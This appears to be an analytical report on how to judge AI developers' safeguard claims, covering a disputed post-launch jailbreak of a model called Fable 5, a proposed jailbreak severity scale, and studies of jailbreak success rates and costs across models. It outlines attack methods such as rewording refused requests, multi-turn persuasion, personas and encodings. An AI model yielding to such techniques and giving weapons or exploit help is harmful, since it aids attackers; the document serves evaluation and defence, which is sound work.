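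The embedded evaluators may not examine misuse safeguards at all. When OpenAI prepared GPT-5.6, Apollo looked for deception and sabotage by the model, and METR measured how well it could carry out long software tasks and judged whether it could automate AI research. AISI and the private red teams attacked the safeguards. If the embedded evaluators keep to their usual subjects, a company could truthfully say that independent experts work inside it, even though those experts do no additional checking of its claims about jailbreaks. At OpenAI, whether they examine safeguards depends on the scope of each agreement. METR's broader access at Anthropic may let its staff look into safeguards, but they would still need the time and specialist skills to test them.

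## Jailbreaks published after launch, and whether they contradict the claims

Once a model is on sale, anyone can attack it without an agreement with the developer, and some people publish a jailbreak within days. Headlines then suggest that the developer's claims about its safeguards were false, and sometimes they were. But Anthropic and OpenAI now say in advance that people will probably find jailbreaks, so a jailbreak alone doesn't refute their claims.

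### Five questions about a reported jailbreak

To judge whether a jailbreak contradicts a claim, it helps to ask:

1. What did the developer promise? A single success can refute a categorical claim but not a comparative one.
2. Did the promise cover this behavior? Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from extracting Claude's standing instructions, for example, and publishes them itself.
3. Were the customers' safeguards switched on? A researcher may have attacked a version without classifiers, or received the answer from a different model.
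4. How much uplift did the answers give? They may contain nothing that an attacker couldn't get from a search engine or a weaker model.
5. How widely did the technique work? It may have worked on a single request or on a whole domain.

Whether a jailbreak contradicts a developer's claim depends on what the developer promised. If it promised that its model would never discuss nerve agents, getting the model to repeat an encyclopedia paragraph about them disproves the claim, even though the result isn't dangerous. If it promised only that its safeguards were better than the last ones, even a dangerous jailbreak may not contradict the claim.

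### What Anthropic said about Fable 5 at launch

When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it hoped to release such abilities to everyone once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". On June 9, it announced that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release" and launched Fable 5. When the new classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer it instead.

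Anthropic gave some evidence for this judgement. An outside partner had sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests one at a time, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with no request. Anthropic had seen no jailbreak succeed on complex, realistic tasks, which seems to imply that some had succeeded on simple ones. A bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. By the same reasoning as for Anthropic's earlier bounty, that result is consistent with testers finding one as often as about every 330 hours.

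The most worrying part of the announcement was that AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak "within a brief initial testing window". AISI had broken every system whose safeguards it had attacked up to the end of 2025, so this early progress suggested that it would probably succeed again with more time. Anthropic released the model anyway. To its credit, it disclosed AISI's progress in the launch post, where customers might see it, and added that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. Its stated goal was to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could catch attackers before they used them at scale.

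### From Amazon's warning to the recall

On the evening of June 11, Amazon called Trump administration officials about a report its researchers had written on Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Amazon was an unlikely accuser because it had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplied much of the company's computing power.

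On June 12, the government asked Anthropic to take the model down. An Anthropic source told Axios the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to comply and no details of the threat. An official told Axios the two sides had already talked for hours early that day. Anthropic left the model up until shortly after 5 p.m., when it received a legal order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. It then withdrew both models from everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. Customers had been able to use Fable 5 for three days.

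The best public description of Amazon's report is in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who runs the company and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic had shown her the report and asked for her opinion, and she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems in this code, but when the researchers reworded the request, it repaired the code, which required finding the flaws. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

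Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by every leading developer. It also repeated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It named AISI as a tester but didn't mention AISI's progress towards such a jailbreak, so someone who read only this statement would have had a more favorable impression of the safeguards than a reader of the launch post.

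### What the parties agree on and what they dispute

Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something it had refused to do when they asked directly, or that Anthropic kept the model on sale until the order arrived. Accounts conflict on most of the rest.

David Sacks, a presidential adviser, gave the government's side in a long social media post, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarized. Unnamed officials gave a similar account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied in its own posts and through people close to the company.

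| Question | Sacks and the officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the technique unlock? | The full cyber abilities of Mythos | A few minor flaws that weaker models also find |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | It got no details at first and never refused to fix anything |
| Were the safeguards good enough? | No, and neither were the first repairs | Yes, and government testers agreed that they were strong |

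On the first question, Anthropic has published test results, while the officials have published nothing comparable. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration that Fable 5 had written. The officials may have had evidence that outsiders haven't seen, since a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the government had run its own tests.

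The two sides may disagree partly about what counts as a refusal. If the government demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model within 90 minutes, and Anthropic argued instead, an official could call that a refusal, while Anthropic could truthfully say it had been willing to discuss a fix. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reported that Amodei had argued in three phone calls that the bypass did not amount to a jailbreak. That would not have reassured officials who thought it obviously was one. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident".

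The accounts of the repairs also differ. The official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the National Security Agency had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if the safeguards were strong in general and weak at this one point, but neither is in CAISI's own words. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* says that CAISI's researchers "described" the safeguards that way, although Anthropic had said only that they "agree".

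Amazon's spokesperson didn't confirm the tests and said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks. That suggests officials approached Amazon, but Axios' sources said Amazon contacted the officials first.

Moussouris sided with Anthropic. She wrote that the behavior in the report was "not a guardrail bypass", because defenders need a model to find, repair and test flaws in this way. But in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), she said that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails". These statements are compatible if the researchers tried to get around the safeguards and reached only ordinary defensive work, but reading either one alone could give the wrong impression.

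About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the export controls. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, quoted their argument that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of the signatories know a great deal about what attackers already have, but their letter is weaker evidence about the Amazon report, which Moussouris said her colleagues had not yet read. Anthropic disagreed with their argument because it considered Mythos 5 better at this work than any other model.

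The recall isn't a reliable measure of how serious the jailbreak was. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a second possible motive, a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak.

### Whether Amazon's finding contradicted Anthropic

Amazon's finding did not refute Anthropic's most specific claims. Anthropic had predicted at launch that there would be jailbreaks, and its claim that nobody had found a universal one still held. The finding counts more against the standard Anthropic had set itself in April, that safeguards should "reliably prevent misuse". If asking differently was enough to change the model's answer, the safeguard was unreliable in that case, regardless of how useful the answer was.

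It is harder to say whether the behavior was in scope. Anthropic explained on June 30 that the technique had reached only the "safety margin" of probably harmless requests. In July it published a detailed list of what the classifiers should block. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
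| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

Most of what Moussouris described belongs in the lower two groups. But Anthropic wrote that it blocks "the automatic generation of exploits", and in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating an exploit. By Anthropic's list, that output looks like something the classifiers should have stopped, even though a small model could have written it. Anthropic published the list only after the dispute, so nobody could have used it on June 12 to settle what counted as a failure.

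The researchers attacked the product that customers were using, so their result can't be dismissed as applying only to a test version. Whether the jailbreak provided uplift is less clear. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the outputs in the report were nearly harmless, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because the researchers had tried it only on known or planted flaws. If they had used it on well-defended software with serious undiscovered flaws, Fable 5 might have found some that weaker models miss, or the classifiers might have intervened. Which of these would have happened is the main open question, and the published accounts don't settle it.

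Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* made the government's best argument more clearly than the government did. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so if people can easily get past them, Fable 5 poses much the same danger as the version Anthropic withheld. This argument is sound, but it depends on the safeguards being easy to get past, and a bypass that reaches only what every other model offers leaves most of the protection in place.

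In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that there had been no jailbreak, but he still thought that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. The parties tended to treat these as a single question, but a company can reasonably pause a product while it checks a warning, even if the warning turns out to be mistaken.

### The return, and a second alleged jailbreak

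On June 26, the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a classifier trained to block the technique in Amazon's report.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Contrary to her first prediction, the new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of Anthropic's tests. But her second prediction held, because Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If the technique helped attackers as little as Anthropic said, the government had made the product worse for defenders while adding very little safety.

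Meanwhile, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny made a second claim, posting what looked like forbidden answers from Fable 5, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. The security expert Bruce Schneier covered the matter on his blog under the unqualified title *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*.

Anthropic examined the examples and, according to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, found that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the others contained only general information from public sources. The first point is plausible because Fable 5 passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and a screenshot of such a conversation could easily mislead people about which model answered. Anthropic also pointed out that someone who talks the model out of refusing still has to get past the classifiers.

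According to Anthropic, some of the answers came from another model, the rest gave no real uplift, and the strongest safeguards held. If so, this jailbreak fails nearly every part of the test. But Anthropic was judging its own product during a dispute with the government, and it had a strong incentive to reach this conclusion. An outside expert with access to the logs could have settled the matter fairly quickly.

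### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments need a common way to say how bad a jailbreak is. It began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

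A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score requires output at the level of an expert, or a significant saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- *Breadth* is the number of different offensive tasks it works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
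- *Ease of weaponization* is how little work and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily attackers could obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. Reviewers may raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

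Adding the scores makes sense if one thinks of harm as a product. Suppose the expected harm $H$ is roughly the capability gain $G$ times the breadth $B$, the ease of weaponization $E$ and the discoverability $D$. Then

$$\log H = \log G + \log B + \log E + \log D.$$

If each score is roughly the logarithm of its factor, the total tracks the logarithm of the harm, and each step up multiplies the harm. This fits Anthropic's description of the scale as "logarithmic in spirit". Multiplying the factors also explains the special rule that a score of 0 for capability gain ends the scoring and makes the jailbreak CJS-0. If $G$ is zero, there is no added harm, however large the other factors are.

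Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same behavior scores CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell, so someone who gets a model to find it gains nothing.

Much of the Fable 5 dispute was about one axis of the scale, capability gain. Any scorer would have rated Amazon's technique high on discoverability once newspapers had described it. On Anthropic's evidence, its capability gain was zero or close to it, and at exactly zero it would be CJS-0 however easy it was to use. If the officials were right that it opened up all of Mythos's cyber abilities, it would probably have scored near the top. With a shared scale, the two sides would still have disagreed, but they would have known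 which experiment to run.

### Developers writing the scale that grades them

The companies drafting the scale sell or host AI models and will benefit if most jailbreaks score low. Anthropic proposes to use the scores to decide how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, so a low score would also save it work.

Some choices in the draft are convenient for developers. The rule about capability gain adopts as a principle Anthropic's main argument of June 12, that other models could do the same. The top score for gain depends on helping experts, so a jailbreak that helped thousands of novices might score lower than it should. A jailbreak also scores lower while the person who reported it keeps quiet, and some developers' bounty terms require that person to keep quiet. Each choice has a respectable reason. Log4Shell shows why the baseline matters, and a secret technique is less dangerous than a public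 one. But a group with different interests might have weighed these considerations differently.

The ban on lowering a score protects less than it seems to, because it applies only after someone has scored the four axes. In the Amazon case, the two sides would have scored capability gain at opposite ends of the scale.

But a useful scale would be hard to write without the developers, who see far more attempted attacks than anyone else. The partners' interests also differ. Amazon reported Anthropic's weakness to the government despite its large investment in the company, and Google competes with Anthropic and has little reason to be lenient. Anthropic published the draft scale early and asked for criticism. Software companies already accept a common score for ordinary vulnerabilities, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System.

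Who applies the scale may matter more than who writes it. If a developer scores its own jailbreaks and publishes only the level, outsiders learn little. If it also publishes the score on each axis and the reasons for it, other experts can dispute specific scores. A government tester such as CAISI could also do the scoring. But the Center for AI Safety cited reports that officials had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations of models. CAISI did publish one with AISI the following month.

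### Kimi, DeepSeek and the "high refusal rate"

The Fable 5 reports may well have exaggerated the danger. Tests of some Chinese models provide a better example of jailbreaks that show that a claim is unfounded.

In July 2026, the security firm Mindgard got two of Moonshot's Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to give advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. It emailed Moonshot on July 27 and again a week later. According to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which drew on the BBC's reporting, Moonshot replied only after the BBC contacted it in September. Moonshot then began an internal review and told Mindgard that in its own tests, its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests.

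That may be true, but such a rate can mean little. FAR.AI later tested a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model gave a compliant answer to only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but to as many as 99.4% with a simple jailbreak. Moonshot could truthfully advertise a 99.7% refusal rate even though the safeguards would barely hinder an attacker who knew the jailbreak.

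In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from another Chinese developer. The model blocked every direct harmful request, but attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the subject. One jailbreak that worked had been public since the previous model. This failure is hard to excuse because DeepSeek could have tried the known attack before launch.

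These cases do much worse on the test than Fable 5. Any claim to refuse dangerous requests covers weapons advice, and the techniques worked across whole domains. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said a jailbroken Kimi would discuss any topic and even suggest other harmful ones, according to *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026), Albanian Daily News' reprint of the BBC's story.

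The evidence is again weak on uplift, because a high rate of compliance doesn't show that a novice could use the answers. Mindgard also sells security testing, so it benefits from alarming results. The danger is easier to judge in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, as TechInformed reported.

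Moonshot's slow reply to Mindgard mattered less than a slow reply would have for Fable 5, because a quick fix would have achieved less. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours and return it with a new classifier. Moonshot had planned to release Kimi K3's weights by July 27, the day Mindgard first emailed, so even an immediate fix would have protected only people using Moonshot's own service or a later download.

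## Everyday content refusals reported as protection against catastrophe

When Mindgard reported that Kimi gave bioweapons advice, Moonshot cited its models' "high refusal rate". A refusal rate can mislead even when it holds up under attack, because it may measure refusals of a different kind of harm. Developers train models to refuse to produce insults, pornography and gore, as well as to refuse help with weapons. A model that reliably refuses the first three can still help someone grow a pathogen, but people easily take good results on them as evidence that it won't.

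### Offensive text and mass-casualty weapons

Brand-safety safeguards, such as refusals of insults, sexual content and gore, protect a company's reputation and its users. OpenAI, for example, further restricts sexual content and gore for ChatGPT users it believes are under 18. Catastrophic-misuse safeguards are instead meant to stop someone from using the model to kill many people or do comparable damage.

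| | Brand-safety safeguards | Catastrophic-misuse safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Offense, distress or embarrassment, spread over many conversations | Possibly thousands of deaths from a single success |
| Who gets past them | Mostly ordinary users and pranksters | A few people who disguise their purpose and keep trying |
| Tolerable failure | A small share of replies | Almost no completed attacks |
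| Suitable test | A large sample of ordinary conversations | Skilled attackers working for days against the full product |

Many harms, such as fraud or bad advice about suicide, don't fit neatly into either column.

OpenAI used a sensible test for everyday content before it released GPT-5.6. It took past ChatGPT conversations, had Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and graded the new replies automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. At that rate, a service that sends a billion replies a day would send 86,000 that break the policy. OpenAI also forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and judged that the model still met its standard. That seems reasonable for this kind of harm. But the same method would reveal very little about misuse for biological weapons, because a sample of ordinary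 conversations may not include any serious attackers.

A developer also can't set a standard for weapons just by demanding a smaller percentage of harmful replies. OpenAI, like Anthropic, thinks a weapons builder would need repeated help, so a single leaked answer matters less. It must be extremely rare for an attacker to get all of that help, and a percentage of replies doesn't measure how often that happens.

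### What the GPT-5.6 content tests cover

OpenAI's card also reports scores for hate and harassment, sexual content and gore, based on difficult conversations drawn from real use. OpenAI ran these tests without system-level safeguards to check whether the model behaved acceptably by itself. The scores therefore don't measure the classifiers and monitors that are supposed to stop a weapons builder who has gotten past the model's refusals.

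OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models did about as well as their predecessors on everyday content, except for gore. The content tests therefore don't support the system card's opening claim that the safeguards are "our most robust yet." OpenAI doesn't mention this in the opening, which moves directly to biological, chemical and cyber risks. Someone who stops reading there could easily think that the chatbot had become safer in every way, or that its handling of everyday content was evidence of protection against weapons risk. The later chapters discuss everyday content and these risks separately.

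Anthropic made this distinction more clearly when it released Claude Opus 4, writing that its ASL-3 deployment measures "do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN", meaning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a user got Opus 4 to write racial slurs, that would not have been a failure of those measures. ASL-3 also included stronger security against theft of the model, but it was no reason to expect Opus 4 to refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks, although the name "AI Safety Level 3" sounds as if it covers every kind of misuse.

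### How an average can conceal a failure

Suppose a benchmark consists of harmful prompts, and a share $w$ of them concern biological weapons. If a model refuses a share $a$ of the everyday prompts and a share $b$ of the weapons prompts, its safety score is

$$S=(1-w)a+wb.$$

Let $w$, the weight on weapons prompts, be 1%. Model A refuses 99% of the everyday prompts and none of the weapons prompts, so it scores 98.0%. Model B refuses 96% of the everyday prompts and every weapons prompt, so it scores 96.0%. Performance on the weapons prompts can change the score by at most one percentage point. A buyer who compares the scores will therefore choose Model A, which helps anyone who asks for a biological weapon.

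Weighting every category equally helps, but does not always correct the ranking. With ten categories, A's score falls to 89.1% and B's rises to 96.4%. But if B refused only 85% of the everyday prompts, it would score 86.5%, below A again. Any choice of weights implies a judgement about how many insults are as bad as one recipe for a pathogen, so it is simpler to publish each category's score separately.

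OpenAI's biology results for three models show how this can happen. The last column is a simple average, which OpenAI did not publish.

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Harmless requests not refused | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% | 94.8% |

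Both safety rates get worse with each model, and the average improves only because the models refuse fewer harmless requests. That helps biologists but does not guard against misuse. OpenAI reported the rates separately and acknowledged a slight safety regression from GPT-5.5, so its readers could see the tradeoff.

Other testers publish a single ranking. *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating the safety of language models, ranked 14 models by their average safety score on tests of severe risks. The top and bottom models were about 13 percentage points apart. No model came first on more than two of the tests, and the paper warned that models with top overall scores could have critical weaknesses on particular tests. An average that added profanity tests to these would probably be even less informative.

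### Safetywashing and what followed

Researchers had already worried that safety scores might measure something other than safety. The title of *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) refers to presenting improvements in a model's general capabilities as progress on safety. The researchers tested dozens of models on 12 general-ability benchmarks and combined each model's results into one capability score, using the direction along which results varied most across models. They then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with the capability score.

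Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capability. The correlation was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 78.7% for MT-Bench, which tests whether people would like a model's answers. A company could therefore train a bigger model, get a better TruthfulQA score and advertise it as safer. On the three jailbreak tests that Ren and colleagues tried, however, the correlations ranged from −28.4% to −42.8%, so more capable models tended to resist jailbreaks somewhat less well.

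Those models, such as Llama 3, date from early 2024. AISI's later competition data have an $R^2$ of 0.097, which implies a correlation of about 0.31 in the opposite direction. The two groups used different attacks and measures, so the change of sign may not mean much. Greater ability did little to protect a model in either case.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) later broadened the criticism. It reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and argued that their designers should borrow from established risk management, use better probabilistic measures, and work out what a benchmark can't measure.

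Ren and colleagues asked whether safety scores really measure capability. Treating everyday refusals as evidence about weapons raises a different question, which is whether one safety score can stand in for another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. The benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, but second from last at resisting malicious instructions planted in the material it was working on. AgentHarm's score doesn't depend on whether the model refused, so a small model may do well partly because it can't finish the task.

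One of their examples shows how little a respectable score can mean. R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' behavior as safe or unsafe. Its main score, $F_1$, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a share $\pi$ of the records are unsafe and a model labels everything unsafe, its precision is $\pi$ and its recall is 1, so

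$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

With 52.7% of records unsafe, this score is 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Scores on one test did predict scores on another when both measured nearly the same thing. Models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist a separate set of jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for general knowledge, though the interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97). So a good result on one kind of harmful request is probably some evidence about similar requests, but developers often give weapons requests protections that other requests don't get.

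### AISI's comparison of biology with other requests

Those extra protections can make a large difference. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Xander Davies (2025) said that a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours on one model, while one for other harmful categories took about ten minutes on the same model.

The UK AI Security Institute gave two likely reasons for such gaps. Companies may build a monitoring system for only one category and rely on the model's own refusals for the rest. Some categories have fewer legitimate uses, so a developer can block more requests without annoying many customers. Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric", and the factor of 30 comes from one unnamed model, so it could be very different for other models.

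In this case the most dangerous category was much better protected than the others. An average across categories would have understated the strength of the biological safeguards, while the five-hour figure alone would have suggested too much protection against other misuse. AISI's "other" categories were still malicious requests, not just rude ones, so the comparison doesn't directly measure how well a refusal to insult people predicts a refusal to help with weapons. But it does show that a company can make one part of a model's behavior hard to attack without doing much to protect the rest.

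### Cisco's 2026 tests

The networking company Cisco ran a much larger comparison, though with less effort per attack. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models from five companies with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request, adopting a persona or escalating gradually.

| Model | Success rate of single prompts | Success rate of multi-turn attacks |
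|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |

The models' ranking changed along with their failure rates. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed on about a third of the single prompts but had the lowest failure rate under longer attacks, at 7.89%. A developer could therefore publish an excellent single-prompt refusal rate for a model that fails when a user keeps trying, as someone seeking to build a weapon has strong reason to do.

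These figures are averages over a very mixed set of topics. In the longer attacks, the success rate across all models was 3.7% for bomb threats, 48% for branded content and 61.3% for murder. Among single prompts, hate speech and profanity had the highest success rates, at 27.5% and 26.5%. These results suggest that a model's overall rate is a poor guide to its rate on any particular subject. They also don't show a simple pattern of models guarding dangerous subjects well and everyday ones badly.

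Even that conclusion needs caution, because Cisco's team deliberately included prompts that were good at breaking models, and a category may look weak because its prompts were better. The bomb-threat figure comes from two successes in 54 attempts. Most categories had only about five longer attacks per model, and a model that withstood all five could have a true failure rate of up to 45% (at 95% confidence, since $1-0.05^{1/5}\approx 0.45$). Conley and Chang warned against drawing conclusions about a single model from so few attempts. They also tested the models without the content filters that a finished product may have, so their results don't show whether a dedicated weapons classifier would have stopped the attacks.

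### Offensive jailbreaks reported as weapons risk

In July 2026, The Next Web's headline *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* continued "Attack success rates hit 88%." The article gave a range of 8% to 88% for 15 models from the same five companies, which matches Cisco's range for longer attacks on all subjects. The 88% is Grok's rate with reasoning off, and it counts any profanity and branded content the attackers obtained, so it does not measure how often anyone got help with a biological weapon.

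The article did contain two findings about weapons, which are better evidence for its alarm. It relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. It also reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and that biology and terrorism experts who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate. Neither finding shows that a novice could have built a weapon.

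The same mistake is common on social media. Davies described how a model can look robust in its system card, and then people quickly post toxic text they got it to produce. The system card and the posts can both be accurate if the developer put its effort into biology, because a slur doesn't contradict a claim about pathogens.

A jailbreak that produces offensive content is still worth following up, because the same technique might work on weapons requests. How likely that is depends on the developer's safeguards. If refusal training is the only barrier, a trick that gets the model to write insults may well get it to write anything, as Mindgard's founder said of Kimi. If a separate classifier checks for biology content, it may block the model's answer even when the trick gets the model to cooperate. Whoever found the jailbreak can report it to the developer, whose testers can then try it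 on weapons questions with all the safeguards on.

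## One developer's safeguards and the risk from all available models

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can fix its own model, but an attacker who wants help with a weapon may switch to a different chatbot. The developer can truthfully say that its safeguards stopped the attacker, even if the attacker then got the same help from a competitor's model. Because of this substitution, judging the danger to the public requires considering every model an attacker could use.

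*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes what follows a refusal as a race. The attacker may find a model with safeguards weak enough that it helps, or may first give up, settle for something less severe, or attract the attention of security staff.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

To see how much attackers could gain by trying different models, Timm and colleagues wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half were technical requests for information with few legitimate uses, and did not mention any harmful purpose. The other half were less technical and openly harmful.

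The team built its attacks from 67 techniques, such as false claims of authority and encodings that disguise a request. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested them in three stages. An attack first had to succeed on half of 8 requests in a domain, then on half of 24 new ones. The team then ran the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests, where they needed the 75% success rate that FAR.AI requires of a universal jailbreak.

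| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 attacks an expert designed | Estimated cost of finding one | Requests answered without any jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | 15 of 360 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | 1 of 360 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 | 1 of 360 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 | 0 of 360 |

For the last column, the team sent each request ten times and counted it if the model complied at least once. Repeating a request up to ten times was therefore enough to get harmful help from Grok on about 4% of the requests.

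The cost column contains two kinds of number. For Grok and Gemini, it is what the team spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The team found none for Sol and Fable 5, so it calculated a minimum. If a universal jailbreak exists, FAR.AI is 95% confident that an attacker searching the same way would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it.

Timm and colleagues also estimated the costs for all four models with a single method:

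$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per query} \times \text{attacks tried} \times \text{queries per attack}$$

The estimate assumes a thrifty attacker who tries each attack on 8 requests, drops the ones that mostly fail, and checks the rest on about 100 requests. It also adjusts for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick give an attacker fewer real options than ten different tricks. By this method, a universal jailbreak for cyber requests costs $206 on Grok and $581 on Gemini. The minimum for the other two models is still $14,200, at least 24 times the cost on Gemini.

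Biology was an exception. The technical report lists no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, although FAR.AI said in its announcement that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested". Extra filtering may explain this. All four companies blocked at least 80% of the direct biology requests before the model could answer, while Google and SpaceXAI blocked none of the cyber requests this way. FAR.AI's grader was also weakest on biology, so the team may have missed some universal jailbreaks there.

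These costs assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, and the team did not check whether the models' harmful answers were accurate. Another attacker might break Sol or Fable 5 for less than $14,200. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but AISI had found one for cyber requests in six hours, and six hours of an expert's time would normally cost far less than that.

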